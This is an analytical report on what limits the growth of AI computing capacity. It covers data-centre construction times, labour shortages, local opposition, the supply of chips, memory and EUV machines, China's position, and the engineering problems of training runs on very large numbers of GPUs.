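Overall, each tenfold increase adds about a year. A simplified model shows why that would matter. Suppose a company multiplies its capacity by ten at each step, and waits half a year for results before ordering the next one:

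Yearly growth factor = 10^(1 / (build time in years + 0.5))

Capacity grows 4.6-fold a year if a site takes one year to build, 2.5-fold if it takes two, and 1.7-fold if it takes four. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2035 instead of 2030.

The two Colossus sites fit the claim about build times surprisingly well, though they are only one pair. When Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt, it had eleven times the capacity of the original Colossus 1 and had taken 350 days longer to build.

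Companies often don't wait for results from one project before starting the next. Amazon had finished the roof of New Carlisle's eleventh building before the first seven opened, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX is planning a site in Arizona while it is still expanding Colossus 2. Many of Anthropic's lenders didn't wait for its revenue to rise either. When projects overlap, a longer build time delays each site without slowing the rate at which new ones open.

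Growth did not slow in 2026 either. The argument was based on the assumption that OpenAI's computing had been growing about 2.2-fold a year, but the company's spending was on course to triple in 2026. The size of the largest site also kept doubling every seven months.

The next two years look less certain. If that trend continued, the largest site would have about 4 million H100-equivalents in October 2027 and 5.3 million at the start of 2028. In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed Goodnight in Texas (2.0 million), Cedar Rapids in Iowa (3.5 million), and Hyperion (3.7 million) as future record holders for that period. It has since cut the projection for Cedar Rapids to 2.25 million, and it now expects 2.8 million at Hyperion, a year later than before.

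This gap could be the start of the slowdown that Epoch AI predicted, but Epoch AI's list is biased towards slow projects because it includes planned sites only after construction has started. A company that builds as fast as SpaceXAI could start construction in late 2026 and have the largest site in early 2028. Companies can also keep increasing their total computing capacity by opening more sites of the same size.

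Epoch AI recognised several weaknesses in its argument. Better tests of AI models could show investors what a larger model is worth before customers use it, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Companies could also make their largest training runs bigger for another year or two by moving chips from other work. A shortage of chip factories would take longer to appear than a shortage of buildings, so one good year for construction doesn't rule it out.

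### Workers and equipment

Many announced projects don't open on time. Nearly 600 US projects, totaling more than 30 GW, had announced opening dates in 2026, but SynMax expected only about 200 of them, totaling 10 GW, to open that year. Archdesk, a construction software company, cites a finding by the research firm Sightline that builders had started work on only about a third of the capacity announced for 2026. It also cites the property firm CBRE, which found that capacity under construction in the main US markets fell to about 6 GW in 2025, the first decline since 2020. CBRE's count covers established markets, so it probably misses many of the giant sites in rural areas.

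*US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a post by the data centre equipment installer Introl, says the US construction industry is short of 439,000 workers. A gigawatt site needs many electricians, pipefitters and technicians at once, often in places where few of them live. At Abilene, thousands of people worked around the clock for a year to finish the first two buildings. The post also reports waits of 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits.

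It is hard to tell how much a lack of workers has delayed the largest sites. The waits at Prometheus and Hyperion have been attributed to power plants. In Santa Clara, California, nearly 100 MW of finished data centres had no electricity because the grid needed upgrades, according to Ambition Capital. The largest AI companies can also pay enough to attract workers from other projects, so the shortage may affect smaller developers more.

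### Opposition from neighbours

In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favour (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant (Fortune, 2026).

Other surveys show opposition growing during the year:

| Survey | Question | Earlier result | Later result |
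|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | opposed to new data centres in their area | 49% (ending in March) | 61% (June–July) |
| Pew Research Center | data centres mostly bad for the environment | 39% (January) | 54% (July–August) |

Gallup and the Annenberg Public Policy Center got very different results in March, 71% and 49%. Gallup asked specifically about AI data centres, and the two surveys may have handled undecided people differently, so the rise within each survey is more reliable than a comparison between them. Pew also found that six in ten people would be uncomfortable with a data centre nearby (Pogorelec, 2026, *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*). But many people had no firm view or knew little about data centres (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*).

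The reasons people gave Gallup for opposing data centres included water use (18%), energy use (18%) and higher utility bills (15%), according to Pluribus News. Gas turbines and diesel generators also pollute the air, and they and the cooling fans make noise. Fortune (2026) cites a report that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre, so few have experienced these problems first-hand. Their fears may therefore be exaggerated, but someone facing a proposal can only judge by what has happened elsewhere.

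On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), quoting Bloomberg, reports that only one town voted in favour of data centres. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds worries about land use and local control. Some local governments had already imposed moratoria, which are temporary bans on new projects. Introl counts 54 of them and says they blocked or delayed $64 billion of construction.

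Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers, found that at least 75 projects worth $130 billion were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. At Epoch AI's estimate of a typical cost, $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, those projects would have a capacity of about 3.4 GW. If the developers' figures exclude the cost of chips, the capacity could be as much as 11 GW. The total includes both cancelled projects and others that may be delayed by only a few months.

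**Disputes over particular sites.** Opponents have had mixed success against the largest projects:

- In Saline Township, Michigan, many residents opposed a $16 billion site for Oracle and OpenAI because of the loss of farmland, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard*. Construction went ahead, and satellite images showed foundation work in March 2026.
- Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centres, although OpenAI's partner SoftBank already has a small project there.
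- In Wilmington, Ohio, the planning commission postponed a decision on an Amazon data centre because of "unanswered questions", GlobeSt reports.
- In New Mexico, the state land office blocked a gas pipeline to OpenAI's 2.45 GW Project Jupiter in March 2026. Environmental groups have asked federal regulators for a longer review, which Cleanview says could delay the site by years.
- In New Jersey, the developer of a site for Microsoft has repeatedly failed to get an air permit for 400 MW of gas engines.

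The last two cases show a disadvantage of on-site power, because opponents can challenge both the pipeline and the air permit.

### The case for building

Supporters say that large data centres bring jobs and tax revenue. In a January survey reported in Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas*, 25% of Americans said data centres were mostly good for local jobs and 15% said they were mostly bad. For local tax revenue, the figures were 23% and 12%. The think tank IFP argues that whoever can build and use the largest data centres will capture much of the economic value of AI, and that the United States could lose its lead if it can't build at this scale.

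Developers have also changed their designs and contracts in response to complaints. At least six of OpenAI's seven US Stargate sites will cool their chips with water that circulates in a closed loop instead of evaporating. This saves water but uses more electricity. For example, Epoch AI estimates that 1.4 GW of computing equipment at a site in Shackelford County, Texas, will need 2 GW in total. In central Ohio, data centres have to pay for at least 85% of the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they use less, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. This protects other customers from paying for power lines that a data centre asked for but didn't need.

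The financial benefit to the public depends on the tax breaks a state gives. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projection by Good Jobs First that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost about $3.3 billion. Companies buy new chips every few years, so an equipment exemption can cost a state much more for a data centre than for an ordinary factory.

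Opposition has not stopped any of the five largest sites, which were all under construction before it became as strong as it is now. It is a bigger threat to sites that still need land, permits or a pipeline. Texas matters most because it has 15 of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, more than any other state, and several of the largest planned ones. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during her campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

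## How many chips and how much memory can be made

A data centre with power and cooling still needs chips, and chipmakers expand more slowly than data-centre builders. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, while a chip factory takes two to three years. Nearly all leading accelerators depend on the same few suppliers. ASML in the Netherlands makes the most critical chipmaking machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes and packages the chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory.

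### From wafer to rack

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. TSMC builds the circuits in layers. For each one, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it through a stencil called a mask, and adds or removes material according to the pattern. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. A wafer of TSMC's 3-nanometre (3 nm) generation has about 70 patterned layers, 20 of which need EUV.

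TSMC then tests the wafer and cuts it into dies, the individual pieces of silicon. It mounts these logic dies, which do the arithmetic, next to stacks of HBM on a thin silicon base with dense wiring. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that packaging, assembly and testing take about eight weeks, and that an accelerator goes on sale about ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished. If the accelerator then takes three months to start running at a site, it starts more than five months after the wafer is finished.

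The table combines Patel's figures for EUV machines and factories with Epoch AI's estimates for the rest.

| Step | Supplier | Output | Growth | Time to expand | Main buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | about 70 in 2026 | 80 in 2027, just over 100 a year by 2030 | several years | all leading chipmakers |
| 3 nm logic wafers | TSMC (about 90%) | 148,000 a month in late 2025 | 1.8-fold in 2025 | 2–3 years for a factory | Apple in 2025 |
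| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $35 billion in 2025 | doubled in 2025 | 2 years for a factory | Nvidia (69% in 2025) |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | 90,000–110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 | 1.9-fold in 2025, 1.4-fold in 2026 | about a year to double | Nvidia (59% in 2025) |

Nvidia has so much of TSMC's 3 nm capacity because it ordered early. Patel says Nvidia signed orders it couldn't cancel while Google and Amazon held back or dealt with delays to their own chips. When Google asked for more wafers after its user numbers surged in late 2025, TSMC was sold out and could offer perhaps 5–10% extra for 2026. Apple is now moving to the newer 2 nm process. Patel's interviewer recalled a SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would have more than 70% of 3 nm capacity by 2027.

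The last step is assembling the accelerators, processors and switches into racks. Several server makers and cloud companies do this work, so it depends less on any one firm. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites an Nvidia statement that the largest cloud companies were installing almost 1,000 of its 72-chip racks a week by April 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, which would fill nearly 1,600 such racks a week. A shortage of cheap parts can still delay expensive ones. According to Patel, TSMC checks whether the circuit board makers, many of them Chinese, can keep up before it commits more wafers.

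### What one gigawatt of chips takes

Meta's site at Aiken runs 58,300 B300s on 129 MW of IT power, so a gigawatt would support about 452,000. Each B300 has two logic dies of nearly the largest size that the machines can print, 26 by 33 mm. About 60 of these fit on a wafer, enough for 30 chips. Some dies fail, and Epoch AI puts the share that pass testing at 50–85% for advanced chips. Assuming that 70% pass and that packaging succeeds 95% of the time:

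Logic wafers = 452,000 ÷ (30 × 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 23,000

HBM = 452,000 × 288 GB ÷ 0.95 ≈ 137 million GB

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 CoWoS packaging wafers in 2025, when it sold 4.5 million chips. That is about 12 chips per wafer, or slightly more counting chips that Nvidia had packaged but not yet sold. A gigawatt therefore needs up to 38,000 of these wafers.

| Component for 1 GW of B300s | Amount | Share of 2025 world supply |
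|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 5 nm family | 23,000 | 0.9% |
| HBM, at $15 per GB | $2.1 billion | 5.9% |
| Packaging wafers | up to 38,000 | 5.9% |

The world's entire 2025 supply of HBM would have been enough for about 17 GW of B300s, while the supply of logic wafers would have been enough for more than 100 GW. The four largest US designers of accelerators (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used 90% of HBM and 87% of CoWoS packaging capacity that year, but only about 10% of advanced logic capacity. This is why memory and packaging ran short first. Logic wafers also go into phones and computers, so AI companies could get more by outbidding other buyers.

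The supply of logic chips will be tighter for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, which uses 3 nm wafers. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin takes 55,000 of them, plus 6,000 wafers of the 5 nm generation and 170,000 wafers of memory. His count is probably higher than the one for the B300 partly because it includes Nvidia's processors and network chips. At the late-2025 rate, the world makes about 1.8 million 3 nm wafers a year, enough for 32 GW of Rubin if none went to phones or laptops.

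### The world's stock of AI chips

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. These chips needed more than 10 GW of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI later estimated that 20.2 million H100-equivalents had been sold through the end of 2025.

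Most of the difference probably comes from timing. Epoch AI published the first figure on 8 January, before chipmakers had reported their fourth-quarter sales. If the stock was growing 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, then 20.2 million at the end of December corresponds to 15.0 million at the end of September. Epoch AI also changed its method on 29 January, after deciding that Google had moved to newer TPUs faster than it had assumed. The change raised its estimate of the TPUs' total computing capacity by 36%.

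Both totals count delivered chips, whether or not they are running yet, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a similar figure for late 2025, roughly 20 million, but it counts individual chips, many of them slower than an H100.

The stock is growing more slowly than before, because growth in the capacity sold each quarter has dropped from roughly 6-fold a year in 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate, to 2.5-fold. The total grows faster than sales at first, then slows to match them. Suppose chipmakers sell 1 million H100-equivalents in the first year and 2.5 times as many in each later year:

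| Year | Sold that year | Total stock | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | |
| 2 | 2.5 million | 3.5 million | 3.5-fold |
| 3 | 6.3 million | 9.8 million | 2.8-fold |
| 4 | 15.6 million | 25.4 million | 2.6-fold |

A November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* found that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, because newer chips also have faster memory and better connections to one another.

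Epoch AI expects Nvidia's shipments in 2026 to total 23 million H100-equivalents, more than all chipmakers had sold through 2025. The number of chips rises by only about a third, from 4.5 million to 5.9 million, so most of the growth comes from faster chips. Google's partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

### Why memory ran short

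HBM is made of DRAM, the same basic memory used in phones and laptops. Manufacturers stack several DRAM dies and connect them vertically, which makes the memory much faster but means that a wafer yields only a quarter to a third as many gigabytes of HBM as of ordinary DRAM. The 137 million GB in a gigawatt of B300s therefore displaces roughly 410 to 550 million GB of ordinary memory, enough for 34 to 46 million iPhones with 12 GB each.

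Accelerators can't easily use ordinary DRAM instead, because answering users' requests depends on memory speed. A chip can only connect to memory along its edges, where space is limited. By Patel's figures, one stack of the HBM used in Rubin transfers about 2.5 terabytes per second, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 terabytes per second for ordinary memory connected along the same length of edge. With ordinary memory, the arithmetic units would be idle most of the time.

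Demand for HBM rose quickly because each new accelerator has more of it. The H100 has 80 GB, the H200 has 141 GB and the B300 has 288 GB. The four US designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024. HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). By the fourth quarter of 2025, these companies were using 97% of the world's HBM. Chinese companies had been large buyers until new US export controls stopped most sales at the end of 2024, so the shortage would probably have been worse without them.

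Memory makers could not increase supply quickly. They lost money in 2023 and built no new factories for several years. Patel says prices took about a year to reflect the extra demand from AI, and the companies then waited another three to six months before starting construction. He expects no significant new factory space until late 2027 or 2028, and Epoch AI also expects the shortage to last through 2027. In the meantime, Micron has bought an existing factory in Taiwan, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines.

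By March 2026, the price of ordinary DRAM had risen from $3–4 per gigabyte to about $12, adding roughly $100 to the cost of an iPhone's memory. Patel expected prices to double again. He also forecast that smartphone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027, mostly because cheap phones would become too expensive to make. Even a smaller drop would free a lot of memory for AI.

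Patel also says that memory is about 30% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, or $180 billion out of $600 billion. That is five times the entire 2025 HBM market. The $180 billion presumably includes ordinary server memory at the new prices. It also includes the profit Nvidia adds when it resells HBM inside its accelerators.

### Will chips set the limit until 2030?

Patel argues that chips, not electricity, will limit AI computing for the rest of the decade. A company that can't get a grid connection can buy turbines, engines or fuel cells from many suppliers, but no other supplier can replace ASML or TSMC. For a few years, AI companies could take over factory capacity that had served phones and computers. Patel thinks little of that capacity is left to take, since Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. He expects factory space to be the main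 constraint in 2026 and 2027, and EUV machines by 2028 or 2029.

His estimate of the ceiling starts with the number of times a machine has to expose a wafer. A gigawatt of Rubin needs about 2 million EUV exposures, of which the 3 nm wafers account for 1.1 million (55,000 wafers with 20 exposures each). A machine can expose 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time:

Exposures per machine per year = 75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000

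Machines needed to make 1 GW a year = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to 3.5 EUV machines for each gigawatt of AI chips made per year. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 of these machines, and he expects them to have about 700 by 2030. If all 700 were used to make AI chips, they could produce enough for 200 GW a year.

ASML would find it hard to increase production much faster. Patel says ASML's supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies. Each machine needs about 18 nearly perfect mirrors, which Carl Zeiss makes with a small group of specialists, and installing a machine at a customer's factory takes many months. The suppliers have also been through several booms and busts, so they plan for less growth than AI companies ask for. Money is a smaller obstacle. Three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of computing they make possible each year costs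 about $50 billion.

But 200 GW a year is a very high limit. Patel estimates that the United States is adding about 20 GW in 2026. Going from 20 to 200 GW in four years means growing 1.8-fold a year, and accelerators also do about 40% more computation per watt each year. Yearly additions of computing capacity could therefore keep growing at the current rate of about 2.5-fold a year. If AI got only half of the EUV machines, growth would slow to about 2.1-fold. On Patel's numbers, the supply of these machines would make it hard for growth to speed up, but it would not force a sharp slowdown before 2030.

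The ceiling looks low compared with what companies say they want. Sam Altman has talked about OpenAI adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 GW a year, and Elon Musk wants to put 100 GW a year into space. If Anthropic and Google each wanted as much as OpenAI, as Patel thinks they might, the four companies' plans would total more than 250 GW a year. The companies may never find the money or the customers for some of these plans.

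The ceiling could also rise. Patel's calculation doesn't include improvements in the machines' speed, although ASML has increased it a lot in the past. Memory makers hope to build DRAM in many layers by the end of the decade or soon after, which would give far more memory per exposure. But future accelerators may need more EUV exposures per gigawatt than Rubin does.

Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Dylan Patel, suggested making AI chips in older 7 nm factories. Dylan Patel replied that these chips would be much worse than one would expect from their arithmetic speed, because smaller chips have to exchange more data over slow connections. He gave the example of Blackwell chips, which can serve some models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, Hopper. But both generations use nearly the same manufacturing process, so most of that gain must have come from better design and networking.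 Some of those improvements could carry over to chips from older factories, as Dylan Patel partly conceded. AI companies desperate enough for computing may accept larger, less efficient chips.

Past shortages are another reason for caution. In late 2024 and early 2025, AI companies used 98–99% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, and packaging seemed to be the main limit on the industry. TSMC nearly doubled its capacity during 2025, and by the second quarter the share they used had fallen to 83%. Packaging capacity is easier to expand than a chip factory, though, so the memory shortage will probably last longer.

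The clearest evidence against Patel's view would be finished accelerators piling up because buyers lacked the space or power to run them. In January 2026, Nvidia had $8.8 billion of finished goods in stock, valued at production cost. These included about 700,000 H200s that it probably meant to sell in China once it had permission. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia would sell most of the rest within about a quarter, which suggests normal stock rather than a surplus.

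Individual companies have faced different limits. Patel says Google bought many Nvidia GPUs because it couldn't get enough TPUs made to fill its data centres. Unfinished buildings or a late power plant have at times held back Microsoft and Meta. Chips are most likely to be the main limit in 2026 and 2027, because memory makers can't open new factories any sooner. After that, whether chips remain the main limit depends on how far ASML and its suppliers decide to expand.

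### China: plenty of electricity, few chips

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but it has far fewer AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Perhaps a third of China's share was smuggled in. US export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the best accelerators, as well as the EUV machines and most of the foreign HBM they would need to make their own.

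Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. They add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The breakdown shows how much memory matters:

| Huawei chips in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | slower, non-HBM memory |
| 430,000 | stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
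| 80,000 | other smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory makers to expand quickly, shrinking Nvidia's advantage in HBM supply from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computation per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplied together, the 2028 figures give Nvidia about a 100-fold lead, so Huawei would have around 1% of Nvidia's output that year if it used only Chinese HBM.

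One of Huawei's own sites, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. A November 2026 report by Ben Cottier, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, put the site's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. After the later revision to Colossus 2, the share is about 5.5%.

| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | Power per H100-equivalent |
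|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2.1 kW |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 0.84 kW |

Horinger needs about 2.5 times as much power for the same peak computation. That would be tolerable if the site had enough electricity and Huawei could make enough chips. But Epoch AI expects the site to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, after more than four years of construction.

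These estimates are less certain than those for American sites. On 6 November, Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei site, Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because it changed its view of which chips were there. Its estimate of the site's power hardly changed.

Cheaper construction helps China a little. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400 MW building costs $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. That saving is about a tenth of the typical American total of $38 billion per gigawatt, including chips. Higher hardware costs can easily cancel it out. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system is nearly twice as fast as an Nvidia GB200 rack but costs more than twice as much, at about $8 million compared with $3.2–3.5 million.

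*Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, July 2026) reported a claim that Z.ai had finished a gigawatt site with only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. At Horinger's 1.5 kW per chip, a gigawatt of IT power would need about 660,000 accelerators, or 44% of what Huawei was expected to make that year. The report also mentioned several clusters of 10,000 chips, each of which would need only about 15 MW. The gigawatt is therefore probably the power the site could eventually use, and most of the space may stay empty until Z.ai can get more chips.

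China's shortage is strong evidence that electricity and buildings are not enough without chips, but it doesn't show that chip supply will limit American companies, which can buy from TSMC and all three HBM makers. China's shortage may ease with time. Patel expects China to make all of its own older-type lithography machines by 2030. He thinks it will also have working EUV machines by then but won't yet be able to produce them in large numbers.

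## Making hundreds of thousands of chips work as one machine

To use a whole site for one training run, a company has to keep its chips exchanging results every few seconds for months, even though some fail every day. The largest run a company has confirmed used a little more than 100,000 GPUs, although several sites now have at least three times as many.

### Four ways to divide a training run

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and calculate the gradient, a number for each parameter that shows which way to adjust it and by how much. They then update the parameters and start the next step. A batch contains millions of tokens, and a model with trillions of parameters is far too big for one chip, so engineers have to divide both the text and the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*,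 describe four ways to do this:

| Method | What each chip or group gets | What the chips exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | a full copy of the model and part of the batch | gradients | once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | a few consecutive layers | the results of one layer, passed to the next | at each boundary between groups |
| Tensor parallelism | part of the arithmetic within a layer | partial results, which they add up | several times per layer |
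| Expert parallelism | some of the model's "experts", separate parts that each handle only some tokens | tokens, sent to the right expert and back | twice per expert layer |

Large runs combine these methods. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta test in which 98,304 H100s held 12 copies of a model with several trillion parameters. Each copy was spread over 8,192 GPUs.

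The methods create very different amounts of traffic. With data parallelism, the copies first add up their gradients and then distribute the totals:

Numbers received per copy per step = 2 × parameters × (copies − 1) ÷ copies

Suppose a model with 2 trillion parameters is trained in 12 copies, as in Meta's layout. Each GPU handles 244 million parameters and receives about 450 million numbers per step, or 0.9 gigabytes at two bytes each. At the 43 gigabytes per second that Meta measured for this kind of exchange, the transfer takes 0.02 seconds, whereas a whole step took about 20 seconds.

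Tensor parallelism needs much more traffic. If k chips share each layer in the simplest way, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula becomes:

Numbers received per chip per token = 4 × layers × layer width × (k − 1) ÷ k

Meta's Llama 3 405B has 126 layers with a width of 16,384. When eight H100s share each layer, each chip receives about 7.2 million numbers per token. The arithmetic for each token takes about 0.76 milliseconds. The transfer takes 0.03 milliseconds over the fast links inside a server, but would take 0.29 milliseconds over the network between servers, more than a third as long as the arithmetic.

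### Fast links and slow links

NVLink, the network inside Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, can deliver about 900 gigabytes per second to each GPU. The network between racks typically delivers 100 gigabytes per second or less. Delay also grows with distance. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Meta's clusters, a message to another rack in the same zone takes 7 times as long as one within a rack, a message to another zone takes 15 times as long, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long.

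Engineers keep tensor parallelism on the fast links because the chips usually have to wait for its results. Data parallelism can use the longest links because the chips can send gradients for some layers while they are still calculating the others. Meta placed each of its 12 copies of the model within one building or zone, and only the gradients travelled between the four buildings.

### Why more chips bring diminishing returns

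If the batch stays the same size, adding chips shortens only part of each step:

Time per step = arithmetic for the batch ÷ total speed of the chips + waiting that can't overlap with arithmetic

For example, suppose that a training step on 100,000 chips takes 10 seconds of arithmetic and 1 second of waiting. On a million chips, the arithmetic takes 1 second, but the waiting takes as long as before. Ten times as many chips make the step only 5.5 times as fast, so utilisation falls by almost half. Meta began to see this effect with Llama 3, when it doubled the number of GPUs from 8,192 to 16,384 without enlarging the batch and utilisation fell from 43% to 41%.

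A larger batch gives each chip more work between exchanges, but it helps only up to a point. The gradient from a batch is an estimate, and once the estimate is accurate, more text barely improves it. A common approximation is:

Steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

Increasing the batch from the critical size to ten times that size reduces the number of training steps by 45%, but the chips have to process 5.5 times as many tokens. The critical size tends to grow as training proceeds, so companies can use larger batches in larger runs. Llama 3's training ended with batches of 16 million tokens. Meta's later test probably used larger ones. If the model in that test had 3 trillion parameters, the reported speed and step length imply about 50 million tokens per batch.

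The steps also have to run one after another, as do the layers within each step. The table shows how little time this leaves per step if a run has to finish in 100 days, with batches of 16 million tokens and the common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Training operations | Parameters | Steps | Time available per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 × 10^26 | 1.7 trillion | 2.1 million | 4.1 s |
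| 5 × 10^27 | 6.5 trillion | 8.1 million | 1.1 s |
| 10^28 | 9.1 trillion | 11 million | 0.76 s |
| 10^31 | 290 trillion | 360 million | 0.024 s |

Each training step goes through every layer of a model twice, once forwards and once backwards, so a model with 200 layers needs 400 layer passes per step. If delays in the chips and the network make each pass take at least 50 microseconds, a step takes at least 0.02 seconds. For the run in the last row, these delays would take up almost all the time available for each step, however many chips it had.

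Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated these limits with a more detailed model, assuming H100s and a three-month run. Utilisation fell noticeably in runs above about 10^28 operations. With the fastest links available between servers, the threshold rose to about 10^30, and delay made runs above about 10^31 impossible. They thought better links could raise the limits by at most a factor of 100. Beyond that, developers would need much larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers.

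Colossus 2 could do about 5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation, half the lowest threshold. But the estimate is theoretical, and its simplifications mostly make large runs look easier than they are. Measurements are scarce. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes a run on 4,096 GPUs that was already limited more by communication than by peak arithmetic speed. The largest run in MLPerf Training 6.0, the 2026 round of an industry benchmark, used 8,192 GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*.

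The best evidence at a larger scale is Meta's test, in which each of 98,304 H100s did about 450 trillion operations per second. That is 46% of the chip's peak for 16-bit arithmetic, a higher share than Llama 3's training reached on a sixth as many GPUs. If the test used 8-bit arithmetic, it is only 23% of the 8-bit peak. Either way, Meta could keep nearly 100,000 chips reasonably busy as long as none of them failed.

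### How often something breaks

In an ordinary training run, one failed GPU stops all the others, because no copy of the model can start the next step without the complete gradient. If failures are independent:

Time between interruptions = average time between failures per chip ÷ number of chips

In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. That is one every 3.1 hours, or one per chip every 5.8 years. The table extends this rate to larger runs and compares it with three later figures.

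| Failure rate | Time between failures per chip | 16,384 chips | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | 5.8 years | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs | 9.5 years | 5.1 hours | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | 3.4 years | 1.8 hours | 18 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Google's simulations | 1 year | 32 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute |

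The figures in the second and third rows both come from Salpekar and colleagues, but they are inconsistent. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a 100,000-GPU job would be interrupted every 50 minutes if each server had eight GPUs. The paper instead gives 18 minutes, described in one place as an estimate and in another as production data. Newer hardware or a less settled cluster could explain the higher failure rate, but the paper doesn't give a reason.

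Real failures are also not fully independent. A faulty version of the software in Meta's solid-state drives affected many servers, and a cooling problem can shut down a whole building. Some machines fail repeatedly. In the 32,000-GPU job, Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to only seven servers. These errors are especially hard to find because a chip can produce wrong numbers without crashing. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million.

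After a failure, engineers normally replace the faulty server and restart the run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. Restarting takes longer in a larger run. Setting up the connections between GPUs took Meta 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, even with its own improved software. The first step after a restart can also take several minutes. In total, a restart at 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes:

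Useful share of time = (18 − 10) ÷ 18 = 44%

This leaves out the work done since the last checkpoint, which the chips have to repeat after a failure. Saving more often reduces that loss, but each save takes time. The best interval between saves is approximately the square root of 2 × the time to save × the time between failures. If each save pauses the run for 10 seconds, saving and repeated work together take up about 4% of the run's time at Llama 3's failure rate and 14% with a failure every 18 minutes.

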